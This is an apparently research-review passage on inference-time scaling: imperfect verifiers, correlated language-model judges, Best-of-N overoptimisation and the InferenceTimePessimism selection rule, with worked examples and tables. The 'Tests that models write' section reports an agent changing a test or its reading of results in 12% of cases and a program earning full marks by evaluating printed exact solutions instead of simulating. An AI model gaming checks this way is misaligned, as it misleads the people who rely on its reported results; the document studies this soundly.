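In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect of incomplete unit tests on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as right only if it also passed the extended versions, which have many more tests. They used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP. One wrong program, meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list, also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

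Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. This limits how far sampling can make up for a weak model. If a strong model's accuracy in one attempt exceeds the share of a weak model's passing programs that are correct, the weak model cannot catch up, however many samples it draws. Several models fell short of GPT-4o in this way. The pattern came largely from tasks with poor tests. Fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks.

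Iyengar reanalysed these data and reports that false positives rise with model strength, which seems to be the opposite result. But Stroebl and colleagues counted the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, while Iyengar counted the share of *wrong* programs that pass, which rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both results can hold because a stronger model can make subtler mistakes but far fewer of them. Suppose that a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If every right program passes, 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

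Reward models with a fixed threshold show a similar effect, but adjusting the threshold can remove it, which isn't possible with a set of tests. In Iyengar's comparison of two Llama models, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker one's under 16 of 19 reward models. After Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed, this was true of only 9.

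### When a wrong answer has a cost

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer, but in practice a hidden bug can be much worse than an admission of failure. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a reward of 1 for a correct program, a penalty of 0 to 8 for a wrong program that passed the tests, and zero if no program passed within K attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best K was 5 or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

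This needs explaining, because on a single task with known rates the best K is either zero or as large as possible. The odds that a passing answer is right are the same on every attempt. In the worked example they are 27 to 7, so more attempts always help if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 3.9 times the value of a right one. If the penalty is larger, even one attempt is a mistake.

A finite best K comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance that a program is right, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. All right programs pass, and so do a quarter of wrong ones. Working through the attempts gives:

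| Attempt | Chance that it ends with a right program | Chance that it ends with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

The first attempt produces a passing program for most of the easy tasks. By the third, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does more than about five times as much, it is best to make no attempts. The share of tasks solved keeps rising towards 72% as attempts are added. Stroebl and colleagues report a downward bend in the net reward, not in the success rate.

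The best stopping point varies widely between models. The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose steeply with K for Llama 3.1 70B. It rose slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, which made many more attempts worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong program was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference, and they did not measure how much harm a wrong program does in any real deployment.

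### Tests that models write

HumanEval comes with tests written by people, but a deployed system often has to write its own. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from recent models that wrote engineering simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program for a vibrating elastic solid only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. GPT-5.6 Luna allowed a margin of error larger than the movement it was supposed to calculate, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. In one part of the analysis, the agent responded to a discrepancy by changing the test or its reading of the result in 12% of cases.

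More tests of the same kind may not help. *Verification Trap* (2026) kept the pool at 64 candidates and raised the number of model-written tests from 5 to 30, on problems that contained a false premise. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of avoidable wrong selections did not change on HumanEval+ and fell by 2.6 points on MBPP. If the tests are based on the same misunderstanding as the program, adding more of them can still leave the bug undetected.

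Expert-built tests have flaws too. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a benchmark audit that found 28 defects in the verifiers. Of these, 24 caused correct work to be rejected and two caused incorrect work to be accepted. In one of those two cases, a 134-line program earned full marks on a fluid-simulation task by evaluating exact solutions printed in the task's specification instead of running a simulation.

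False rejections usually do less damage because the system can draw another sample. Stroebl and colleagues noted one exception, a verifier that rejects every right answer to a task, but were unsure whether this happens in practice. It does happen with programs that models write to check the work of AI agents. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests such programs, reports that between 68 and 75 of the 222 verifiers in one batch rejected every test case for their task. For such a verifier, *a* is zero and more samples cannot help.

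### Asking more judges

Language-model judges can be far more lenient than tests. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), a weak judge and a strong judge each rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's wrong answers to reasoning problems written in ordinary language. Raising f to 0.5 in the worked example lowers the ceiling from 79% to 44%.

Taking a majority vote of several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because judges often accept the same wrong answers. With independent errors, three judges, each with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, would have a combined t of 0.972 and a combined f of 0.028, which would raise the ceiling from 79% to 94%.

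Iyengar models this by giving each answer its own probability q that a randomly chosen judge accepts it. A majority of many judges accepts almost every answer with q above one half and rejects almost every answer with q below it. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false acceptance rates with one judge, and T_k and F_k the rates for a majority of k judges. Asking k judges lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

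F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

A majority vote lowers the ceiling only if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Suppose 60% of wrong answers have q = 0.75 and the other 40% have q = 0.05. One judge accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts 60%. If every judge accepts the same 90% of right answers and rejects the rest, the panel also accepts 90%. With p = 0.4, the ceiling then falls from 56% to 50%. But if every right answer has q = 0.6, the panel accepts all of them instead of 60%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% even though more wrong answers pass.

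Real judges can fall on either side of this condition. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers from Llama 3.1 70B, choosing a judge at random for each call. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to nine raised the false acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% and the true acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5%, a smaller proportional increase. The ceiling fell on 61% of problems, but the average ceiling barely moved and success changed by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, the same change cut the false acceptance rate by a quarter and raised the true acceptance rate by 7%. Success improved by 1.2 points at N = 4 and 4.8 points at N = 64.

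Using models from different companies does not make the errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of effectively independent votes among k judges is

k / (1 + (k - 1)φ)

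Kohli measured a correlation of φ = 0.39 between judges, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for independent judges of the same quality. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation.

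Some of those errors may come from questions on which people disagree, but the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 2.0 on a separate test of choosing the better of two answers. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, with one exception. That method was unstable, doing better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority vote on another.

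A stricter rule is to accept an answer only if every judge does. A wrong answer that each judge accepts 75% of the time would pass ten independent calls only 6% of the time. The rule also rejects some right answers, so more samples are needed, but this does not by itself lower precision. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) traces the remaining limit to blind spots, which are wrong answers that the judges accept almost every time and that further calls cannot remove. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which used a set of problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, the share of wrong answers rejected likewise rose with the number of judgments and then levelled off.

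Averaging numerical scores from repeated calls has a similar limit, because it reduces random variation between calls but not a bias that every call shares. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with sixteen.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

More samples, a better base model and more judge calls all draw on the same budget. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, is one of several methods that use labelled data to decide how to spend it. SPLIT starts with a small pilot, typically 8 to 64 samples per task, each labelled right or wrong. From the pilot it estimates how difficulty varies across tasks, how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers, and how strongly errors coincide between models and between judge calls. It then uses the formulas to predict average success for each combination of models, sample numbers and judge calls or thresholds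 within the budget, and picks the best.

Extra samples help less when problems vary in difficulty. A single attempt by Llama 3 8B solves, on average, 27% of the 128 MATH problems that Iyengar used. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time, but the real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. The system also has to select the right answer from its samples. With thousands of samples, coverage (the share of problems with at least one right answer) reaches 98%, while the accuracy of majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, stays near 43%. Someone who chose the number of samples by coverage alone would therefore keep adding samples that didn't improve the system's answers.

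Iyengar calibrated SPLIT on half of the tasks in each benchmark and tested its choices on the other half, across a range of budgets. The table shows how many percentage points each choice fell short of the best one in hindsight. The fixed rules include always using the strongest model and always asking the most judges.

| Tasks and verifier | SPLIT | Best fixed rule | Worst fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
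| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | 11.95 | 19.81 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | 0.94 | 3.74 |
| MATH-500, language-model judges | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.69 |
| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | 1.20 | 3.84 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, patch judge | 0.33 | 2.62 | 3.58 |

The large gap on MATH is due as much to the weakness of the fixed rules as to the strength of SPLIT. The smallest budgets don't cover even one sample from the 70-billion-parameter model, so the rules that require it return nothing. On CodeContests, a set of competitive-programming problems, SPLIT's advantage over always using the strongest model was not statistically significant. When Iyengar set each large-model sample to use little more of the budget than a small-model sample, always using the strongest model beat SPLIT by about half a point.

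The results also depend on the version of SPLIT. The shortfall of 0.33 points on SWE-Bench Verified comes from a version that lets the judge's accuracy vary between issues. A version that assumes the same accuracy for every issue fell short by 2.36 points, hardly better than a fixed threshold. Iyengar's automatic method for choosing between the two fell short by 0.56 points.

SPLIT is better at choosing between options than at forecasting their success. On MATH, its largest error in predicting success averaged 11 points, but most of that error was common to all the options, so it did not change their order. With a simulated verifier and budgets up to 8,192 samples, SPLIT's forecasts were off by 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a fitted power law. With real unit tests, its advantage shrank to about half a point. SPLIT was less accurate than the power law at predicting the success of the top-scored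 answer on SWE-Bench Verified, with an error of 3.3 points against 1.6. That success depends on the few answers at the very top of the score range, and a small pilot contains hardly any of them.

The formula also implies that the system can stop sampling once one answer passes, because further samples cannot improve the expected result when it chooses at random among passing answers. In simulations based on the CodeContests data, stopping at the first passing program matched the original plan's success while using 5% to 25% less of the sampling budget. Using the remainder on unsolved tasks raised success by about half a point.

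All of this assumes that samples are independent once the task is fixed and that the pilot resembles later use, but either assumption can fail. Iyengar calibrated on the oldest of 175 software agents and predicted how many issues the whole collection would solve. The forecasts from small pilots were far too low because the later agents were much stronger. A new base model can also change the false acceptance rate of the same tests, which rose from 1.5% to 31% on HumanEval, so a developer who switches models needs a new pilot even if the verifier stays the same.

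## InferenceTimePessimism, a selection rule with a guarantee against degradation

When a system picks at random among the answers that pass a fixed threshold, its success levels off as N grows, because extra samples don't make it favour the highest scores. But Best-of-N has only one setting, N, so drawing more samples also means relying more on the score. InferenceTimePessimism, which Huang and colleagues proposed alongside their analysis of Best-of-N, has separate settings for these. N sets how much computation to use, and β limits how strongly the rule can favour a high-scoring answer. If β is fixed, this limit still holds as N grows.

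### The procedure

Let R_max be the highest score that an answer can get. For each prompt, the system does the following:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight w(y) = max(0, (r(y) - λ) / β), where the cut-off λ is the number that makes the N weights average exactly 1.
3. Draw up to N fresh answers, one at a time, and accept each with probability w(y) / M, where M = (R_max - λ) / β is the largest possible weight. Return the first accepted answer.
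4. If step 3 accepts nothing, return one more draw from the base model.

Answers that score below the cut-off, λ, get no weight, and above it the weight rises linearly with the score. To find λ, the system first assumes that every answer scores above it, which makes λ the average score minus β. If the lowest-scoring answers fall below that value, the system drops them and recalculates λ from the rest, repeating this until all the remaining answers score above λ. Sorting the scores takes most of the time, so finding λ takes little compute compared with generating the answers.

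Take the decoy example again, in which 69% of answers are wrong and score 0.2, 30% are right and score 0.7, and 1% are decoys, which are wrong but score 1.0. Set β to 0.158, and suppose that the first batch of ten is unlucky, with six ordinary wrong answers, three right ones and a decoy. The average score is 0.43, so the first guess at λ is 0.272. That is above 0.2, so the six wrong answers drop out. The other four contribute 0.31 to the average score and make up 0.4 of the batch, so the new value is

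λ = (0.31 - 0.158) / 0.4 = 0.38

Each right answer now has a weight of 2.03 and the decoy a weight of 3.92. In step 3, the system accepts every decoy it draws, 52% of right answers and no ordinary wrong ones. Because right answers are 30 times as common as decoys among the fresh draws, 94% of the answers it accepts are right. Best-of-N would have returned the decoy from the first batch.

This procedure is called rejection sampling. The chance that a given draw is y and that the system accepts it is b(y) × w(y) / M, so accepted answers appear in proportion to b(y) × w(y). If the weights average 1 over all the base model's answers, w(y) is the density ratio. The system accepts about one draw in M.

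### A penalty for straying from the base model

The weights come from an optimisation problem. Huang and colleagues measure how far a policy strays from the base model with the chi-squared divergence, which they define as half the average of (w(y) - 1)² over the base model's answers. With unlimited samples, InferenceTimePessimism returns answers from the policy s that maximises

R(s) - β × (chi-squared divergence of s from the base model)

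where R(s) is, as before, the average score of the answers that s returns.

To see why the best policy has straight-line weights, consider raising the weight of one answer slightly. Relative to how common the answer is, the average score rises at the rate r(y), while the penalty rises at the rate βw(y), apart from a constant. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, any increase for one answer requires a decrease for another. At the best policy no such trade can help, so r(y) - βw(y) must have the same value for every answer that the policy ever returns. Calling that value λ and rearranging gives

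w(y) = (r(y) - λ) / β

An answer that scores below λ gets zero weight, and therefore zero probability. The probabilities add up to 1 exactly when the weights average 1.

The name "pessimism" comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a system must choose actions using only data that someone has already collected, and it means assuming the worst where the data are thin. The connection is easiest to see from the inequality behind the Best-of-N bound. For any policy s, the score overrates the returned answers by at most √C_s × ε, where C_s is their average density ratio and ε is the square root of the score's average squared error. For any positive β, that product is at most βC_s/2 + ε²/(2β). So

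Q(s) ≥ R(s) - βC_s/2 - ε²/(2β)

The chi-squared divergence equals (C_s - 1)/2, so maximising the penalised score is the same as maximising the right-hand side. The rule therefore picks the policy with the best guaranteed quality, allowing for the most damaging score error of size ε.

The penalty also caps the density ratio. The cut-off is never lower than the average score minus β, so no weight can exceed 1 + R_max/β. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely as it was under the base model. Suppose the base model produces a worthless answer with a perfect score once in a million draws. With a billion samples, best-of-N would almost certainly return that answer, while InferenceTimePessimism would return it at most about 11 times in a million.

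### Why a KL penalty gives weaker protection

Developers who train models on human preferences usually penalise the KL divergence instead. The best policy under this penalty has weights proportional to exp(r(y)/β), so they grow exponentially with the score.

Suppose the base model produces a worthless answer once in a million draws, and that this answer scores 1 while all others score 0.5. With a KL penalty and β = 0.036, the best policy returns the worthless answer half the time. With a chi-squared penalty and the same β, the best policy returns it 15 times in a million, and β would have to fall to about one millionth for that share to reach half. The results differ because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the density ratio. If the answer were a thousand times rarer, the chi-squared divergence of a policy that returns it half the time would be a thousand times larger, but the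 KL divergence would rise only from about 6 nats to 10.

The worthless answer adds at most one millionth to the score's average squared error. Chi-squared divergence suits this measure of error because both involve squares, as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality requires. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work proving that a KL-penalised policy can fail to achieve the best possible regret, whatever the value of β.

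The same β can impose different amounts of caution under the two penalties, so it is fairer to compare them with each at its best β. In the decoy example, the best KL-penalised policy is right 76% of the time, at β = 0.17, and the best chi-squared-penalised policy is right 95% of the time. Best-of-N at its best N falls between them at 88%.

With a KL penalty, rejection sampling can also require far too many draws. The number needed is roughly the largest density ratio, which can be as high as exp(R_max/β). For β = 0.05 and scores between 0 and 1, the ratio can reach about 485 million, compared with at most 21 under the chi-squared penalty.

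### How success depends on β

With unlimited samples, the success rate in the decoy example depends only on β.

| β | Cut-off λ | Density ratio of right answers | Density ratio of decoys | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.358 | 0 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 58.7% |
| 0.158 | 0.2 | 3.16 | 5.06 | 94.9% |
| 0.065 | 0.5 | 3.08 | 7.69 | 92.3% |
| 0.010 | 0.68 | 2.26 | 32.3 | 67.7% |
| 0.003 or less | 0.7 or more | 0 | 100 | 0% |

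If β is too large, the rule stays close to the base model and keeps returning ordinary wrong answers. As β falls to 0.158, the cut-off rises to 0.2 and the ordinary wrong answers disappear. Lowering β further only shifts probability from right answers to decoys. When β reaches 0.003, the cut-off is 0.7 and only decoys remain.

Any β between 0.033 and 0.177 gives a higher success rate than Best-of-N with its best N. InferenceTimePessimism also needs few samples. If the cut-off is known and β is 0.158, it is right 88% of the time with ten draws and 94% with twenty, then stays at 95% with more. Choosing at random among answers that score at least 0.7 does slightly better, at 97%, because it gives decoys and right answers equal weight, while InferenceTimePessimism still gives decoys more.

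Raising N is therefore safe once β is right, but the right β varies from prompt to prompt. On a harder prompt, for example, only 3% of answers might be correct, with 96% ordinary wrong answers and 1% decoys, and the same scores as before.

| Rule | Success on the original prompt | Success on the harder prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.158 | 95% | 12% | 54% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.023 | 84% | 65% | 75% |
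| Best-of-N, N = 10 | 88% | 24% | 56% |
| Best-of-N, N = 25 | 78% | 42% | 60% |
| Best-of-N, N = 46 | 63% | 48% | 55% |

The best β for the original prompt is far too cautious for the harder one, where right answers need a density ratio of about 17 to make up half of what the rule returns. The best compromise for the pair is β = 0.023. It loses 11 points on the original prompt, but on average across the two it beats Best-of-N with the best single N by 15 points. A developer who tuned β only on easy prompts would do worse than Best-of-N with N = 10.

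### The regret guarantee

Huang and colleagues prove that, if N is at least a constant times (R_max/β) × log(R_max/(βε)), the regret against any comparison policy with coverage C is at most a constant times

√C × ε + βC + ε²/β

N does not appear in this bound. For Best-of-N, the corresponding bound contains the term √N × ε, which grows without limit.

With unlimited samples, the proof takes three lines. Let c be the comparison policy and s the policy that InferenceTimePessimism samples from. Then

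Q(c) ≤ R(c) + √C × ε

R(c) - βC/2 ≤ R(s) - βC_s/2

R(s) - βC_s/2 ≤ Q(s) + ε²/(2β)

The top line limits how much the score can underrate the comparison policy. The middle line holds because s maximises the penalised score, so c cannot beat it. The bottom line is the lower bound on quality from earlier, rearranged. Adding the three gives

Q(c) - Q(s) ≤ √C × ε + βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

The term βC/2 accounts for the loss from too much caution, since a large β keeps s closer to the base model than c is, and ε²/(2β) accounts for the loss from too little. The two terms are equal when β = ε/√C, which makes the whole bound 2√C × ε. No method that works only from samples and scores can guarantee a bound below √C × ε/4, so the rule's guarantee is within a factor of eight of the best possible.

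For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best β is 0.0032 and the bound is 0.063. If β is ten times too large or too small, the bound triples to 0.19. A rough estimate of β is therefore enough to keep most of the guarantee, but a developer still has to know ε and C to within roughly an order of magnitude. Neither can be determined from the reward scores alone, without some information about true quality.

With a finite number of samples, two more things can go wrong. The system estimates λ from a batch, so the weights may not average exactly 1 over all the base model's answers, and step 3 may accept nothing. Huang and colleagues show that the estimate does little harm if the true average weight is between 1/2 and 3/2, which is very likely once N is well above R_max/β. The chance of accepting nothing falls exponentially as N grows.

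At the best β, the rule needs about √C × R_max/ε samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 320 samples, about twice the 159 at which the Best-of-N bound is lowest. With the constants from the proof, the rule would need around 220,000 samples in this case, but researchers rarely try to make the constants tight in proofs of this kind.

No algorithm can avoid the dependence on 1/ε. Huang and colleagues prove that any method using N samples, with N below about 1/ε, has regret of at least order 1/N on some problem with modest C. Their proof uses a base model that gives its i-th answer with probability 3/4^i, and a comparison policy that gives the same answer with probability 1/2^i, up to some large i. Each answer is rarer than the last but has twice the density ratio. A rule that selects from N samples can't make any answer more than N times as likely,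 so it can't match the comparison policy on answers with density ratios above N. Those answers make up on the order of 1/N of the comparison policy's output. C stays modest because each answer adds only 1/3 to it.

Like the bound for Best-of-N, the guarantee can be very loose. In the decoy example, ε is 0.25 and C is 3.3, so the formula gives β = 0.139. The success rate there is 94.7%, but the bound guarantees only 7%. On the harder prompt, the formula gives β = 0.039, where the success rate is 40%, compared with 65% at β = 0.023. The formula minimises a bound for the worst case, which may be very different from the prompt at hand.

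### What the guarantee allows

The guarantee only sets a lower bound on performance. Huang and colleagues warn in a footnote that performance that starts above this bound may still decay towards it as N grows.

The decoy example shows how large such a decay can be. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues use the same N answers for both stages, and if the rule accepts none of them, they return the top-scored answer instead of a random draw. Suppose a developer uses this version with β = 0.01. For any N up to 30, a single decoy in the batch raises the cut-off to 0.7 or higher, which leaves the right answers with no weight. If the batch has at least one right answer and no decoy, only right answers have any weight. The rule therefore succeeds on the same batches as Best-of-N. Success rises to 88% at N = 10 and falls to 74% at N = 30. With unlimited samples, it ends at 68%.

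This is still much better than Best-of-N, which ends at zero, and it does not contradict the theorem, whose bound at β = 0.01 is too weak to guarantee anything. But raising N from 10 to 10,000 at this β loses about 20 percentage points, so the theorem does not mean that more samples never hurt. At β = 0.158, the limit of 95% is higher than anything Best-of-N achieves. Whether more samples help or harm therefore depends on β even under this rule.

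### Experiments on four reward models

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on questions with checkable answers: the GSM8K test set, the college mathematics and college chemistry questions from MMLU (about 100 of each), and 512 problems from the competition-maths dataset MATH. The main experiments used four base models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-Mini, and an appendix adds Phi-3-Small. The reward models were OASST (1.4 billion parameters), GEMMA-RM (2 billion), LLAMA-RM (3 billion) and ARMO-RM (built on Llama 3 8B).

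The experiments generated and stored about 20,000 answers for each question and base model. They then simulated runs with up to 8,192 samples by drawing subsets of these answers, 50 times for each setting. This takes much less computation than generating new answers for every run, and it lets both rules choose from the same pool.

With OASST scores on GSM8K, accuracy under Best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while accuracy under InferenceTimePessimism with a tuned β kept rising. In a separate test at N = 8,192, raising β improved accuracy, lowered the average score of the returned answers and reduced the number of draws the rule needed before accepting one. All three changes match the theory, since OASST was the least reliable of the four reward models and the rule relies less on the score when β is larger.

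The tabulated results compare the two rules at N = 8,192, with the best β for InferenceTimePessimism. They report "lift", the relative change in accuracy compared with a single sample from the base model. A lift of 10 would take accuracy from 50% to 55%. On GSM8K, the lifts with the smallest and largest reward models were:

| Base model | OASST, InferenceTimePessimism | OASST, Best-of-N | ARMO-RM, InferenceTimePessimism | ARMO-RM, Best-of-N |
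|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.87 | -5.61 | 12.44 | 13.12 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.25 | -3.06 | 4.79 | 5.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.15 | -12.10 | 53.19 | 63.69 |
| Llama-3-3B | 5.20 | -4.35 | 29.66 | 30.49 |

With OASST, Best-of-N did worse than a single sample for all four base models, while InferenceTimePessimism did slightly better than one in each case. With ARMO-RM, Best-of-N beat InferenceTimePessimism for every base model, by a small margin for three of them and by about 10 points of lift for Mistral-7B.

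The same pattern runs through all 44 combinations of task, base model and reward model in the tables.

| Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism higher | Best-of-N higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| GEMMA-RM | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| LLAMA-RM | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| ARMO-RM | 4 | 7 | 0 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The two rules' reported error ranges overlap in all but six of the 44 cases. Five of those six favour InferenceTimePessimism, all with OASST, and the sixth, Mistral-7B with ARMO-RM, favours Best-of-N. Both rules were tested on the same questions, so a question-by-question test might detect more differences. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the differences are not statistically significant.

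To see why Best-of-N held up so well with ARMO-RM, they also plotted the scores of all Gemma-2-2B's answers to one GSM8K question. The highest-scoring answer was right, so with enough samples Best-of-N would always be right on that question. If a reward model already underrates answers, further pessimism is unnecessary and may be harmful.

Huang and colleagues varied β for Mistral-7B on several combinations of task and reward model. Over a fairly wide range of values, accuracy fell less with N than it did under Best-of-N, but preventing any fall typically required tuning β. They attribute a dip in accuracy at small β to the rule's fallback, which returns the top-scored answer when the rule accepts none. This happens often when N is small compared with 1/β. They consider the fallback reasonable because Best-of-N usually does well at small N.

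### A fairer comparison with Best-of-N

The tables compare InferenceTimePessimism at its best β with Best-of-N fixed at 8,192 samples, where overoptimisation is likely to be severe. This fairly tests whether the rule is safe at large N, and the OASST results suggest that it is. But the comparison is a poor guide to which rule a developer should use, because anyone with enough labelled answers to choose β could use them to choose N instead. In their appendix, Huang and colleagues say their rule performs similarly to Best-of-N with a properly tuned N.

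Adam Block, one of the paper's authors, later co-wrote *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, which calls the practical relevance of the theoretical gap unclear because optimally tuned Best-of-N mostly outperformed the chi-squared rule in those experiments, either giving better results or matching it with fewer samples. The later paper also proves that the chi-squared rule can fall far short of a simpler one when the goal is a high win rate instead of high average quality.

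The choice of tasks may explain why the two rules performed so similarly. Answers on all three tasks were either right or wrong, and the theory predicts that tuned Best-of-N will be near-optimal in that case. Huang and colleagues left to future work any tests on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as the grading of whole proofs.

Huang and colleagues ran only one experiment on open-ended answers, a small one with 128 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions for chat models. They used Gemma-2-2B as the base model with several of the reward models, and measured how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the returned answer to an ordinary sample from the base model. Because each judgment required a paid query, they repeated the selection only five times per question. The results were too noisy to separate the two rules, although the broad trends resembled those on the other tasks.

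*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) independently tested InferenceTimePessimism on the same three datasets, with the same four reward models, three of the base models and up to 1,024 samples. The rule resisted overoptimisation but stopped improving early, so it missed gains when the score was reliable. Some of this early levelling-off may come from the paper's simplified formula, which makes each weight proportional to the score itself and does not solve for a cut-off. In the decoy example, using this formula is equivalent to setting β to 0.358, which gives a success rate of 58.7% when 94.9% is possible.

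The criticism in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) also applies to the full rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* calls it "overly conservative in practice" because it penalises all unusual answers equally, whether or not the score is likely to be wrong about them. The weight depends only on an answer's score, so a brilliant proof and a decoy that both score 1.0 get the same density ratio. Lowering β to accept more brilliant proofs therefore also accepts more decoys.

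## Choosing at random among the top-scored fraction

InferenceTimePessimism weights each answer by how far its score exceeds a cut-off, so it depends on the scores' numerical values being roughly right. Most reward models learn from comparisons, which record which of two answers people preferred but not by how much. Ved Sriraman and Adam Block therefore measure both success and error by comparisons in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Conference on Learning Theory, 2026). They prove that, on this measure, Best-of-N is close to optimal when N is well chosen. It still gets worse when N is too large, so they propose keeping a fixed top-scoring fraction of the answers and returning one of them at random.

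### Measuring success by comparisons

The win rate of a selection rule is the chance that the answer it returns is truly better than a fresh sample from the base model, with ties counted as half. The base model itself has a win rate of 50%. When every answer is either right or wrong, and the base model is right with probability p, the win rate is

(1 - p + success rate) / 2

In the decoy example, where p is 0.3, a rule that is always right has a win rate of 85%. Best-of-N at N = 10, which is right 88% of the time, has a win rate of 79%.

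Sriraman and Block measure the quality of a score in a similar way. Their pairwise error, ε_pw, is the average error over pairs of answers drawn from the base model. A pair counts as 1 if the score reverses the true order, ½ if it ties two answers that differ in quality or ranks one above the other when they are equally good, and 0 if it agrees with the truth. In the decoy example, 0.6% of pairs contain a right answer and a decoy, and the score reverses their order. Another 1.4% contain an ordinary wrong answer and a decoy, which should tie, but the score ranks one above the other. The pairwise error is therefore about 1.3%.

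Best-of-N uses only the order in which the scores rank the answers. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change that order or the pairwise error, but it can greatly change the average squared error.

Developers usually train reward models by fitting scores to recorded preferences under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Nobody observes a true numerical quality, and Sriraman and Block doubt that one exists in any meaningful sense. Their analysis still assumes a true ranking, in which every pair of answers has a definite winner or is a tie, although human judges often disagree about which of two answers is better.

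### How good tuned Best-of-N is

Whether Best-of-N can match a comparison policy c depends on how often c returns answers that the base model rarely produces. Sriraman and Block measure this with

E(M) = the average of max(0, c(y)/b(y) - M) over answers y drawn from the base model

E(M) is the share of the comparison policy's output that a rule cannot reproduce if the rule can make each answer at most M times as likely as the base model does. In the decoy example, a policy that returns only right answers makes each of them 3.3 times as likely, so E(M) is zero once M reaches 3.3. At M = 2, a rule can return right answers at most 60% of the time, so E(M) is 0.4.

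With regret now meaning a gap in win rate, the regret of Best-of-N is at most about

N × ε_pw × log(1/ε_pw) + E(N / log(1/ε_pw))

The first term covers errors in the score. Best-of-N returns any given answer with at most N times its probability in a single sample. The score and the truth therefore disagree on a pair made up of the returned answer and a fresh sample at most N times as often as on a pair of fresh samples. The second term covers the part of the comparison policy that N samples are too few to reproduce. The proof imitates that policy by accepting some samples and rejecting others, which fails with probability about exp(-N/M). Keeping this probability small requires M to be somewhat smaller than N, which introduces the logarithm.

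Raising the limit M lowers E(M) but increases the other term. E(M) is at most C/(4M), where C is again the coverage of the comparison policy. If C = 10 and ε_pw = 0.001, and we ignore the logarithm, the best limit is M = 50. Each term is then at most 0.05, so the total is at most 0.1. In general, the best total is around √(C × ε_pw).

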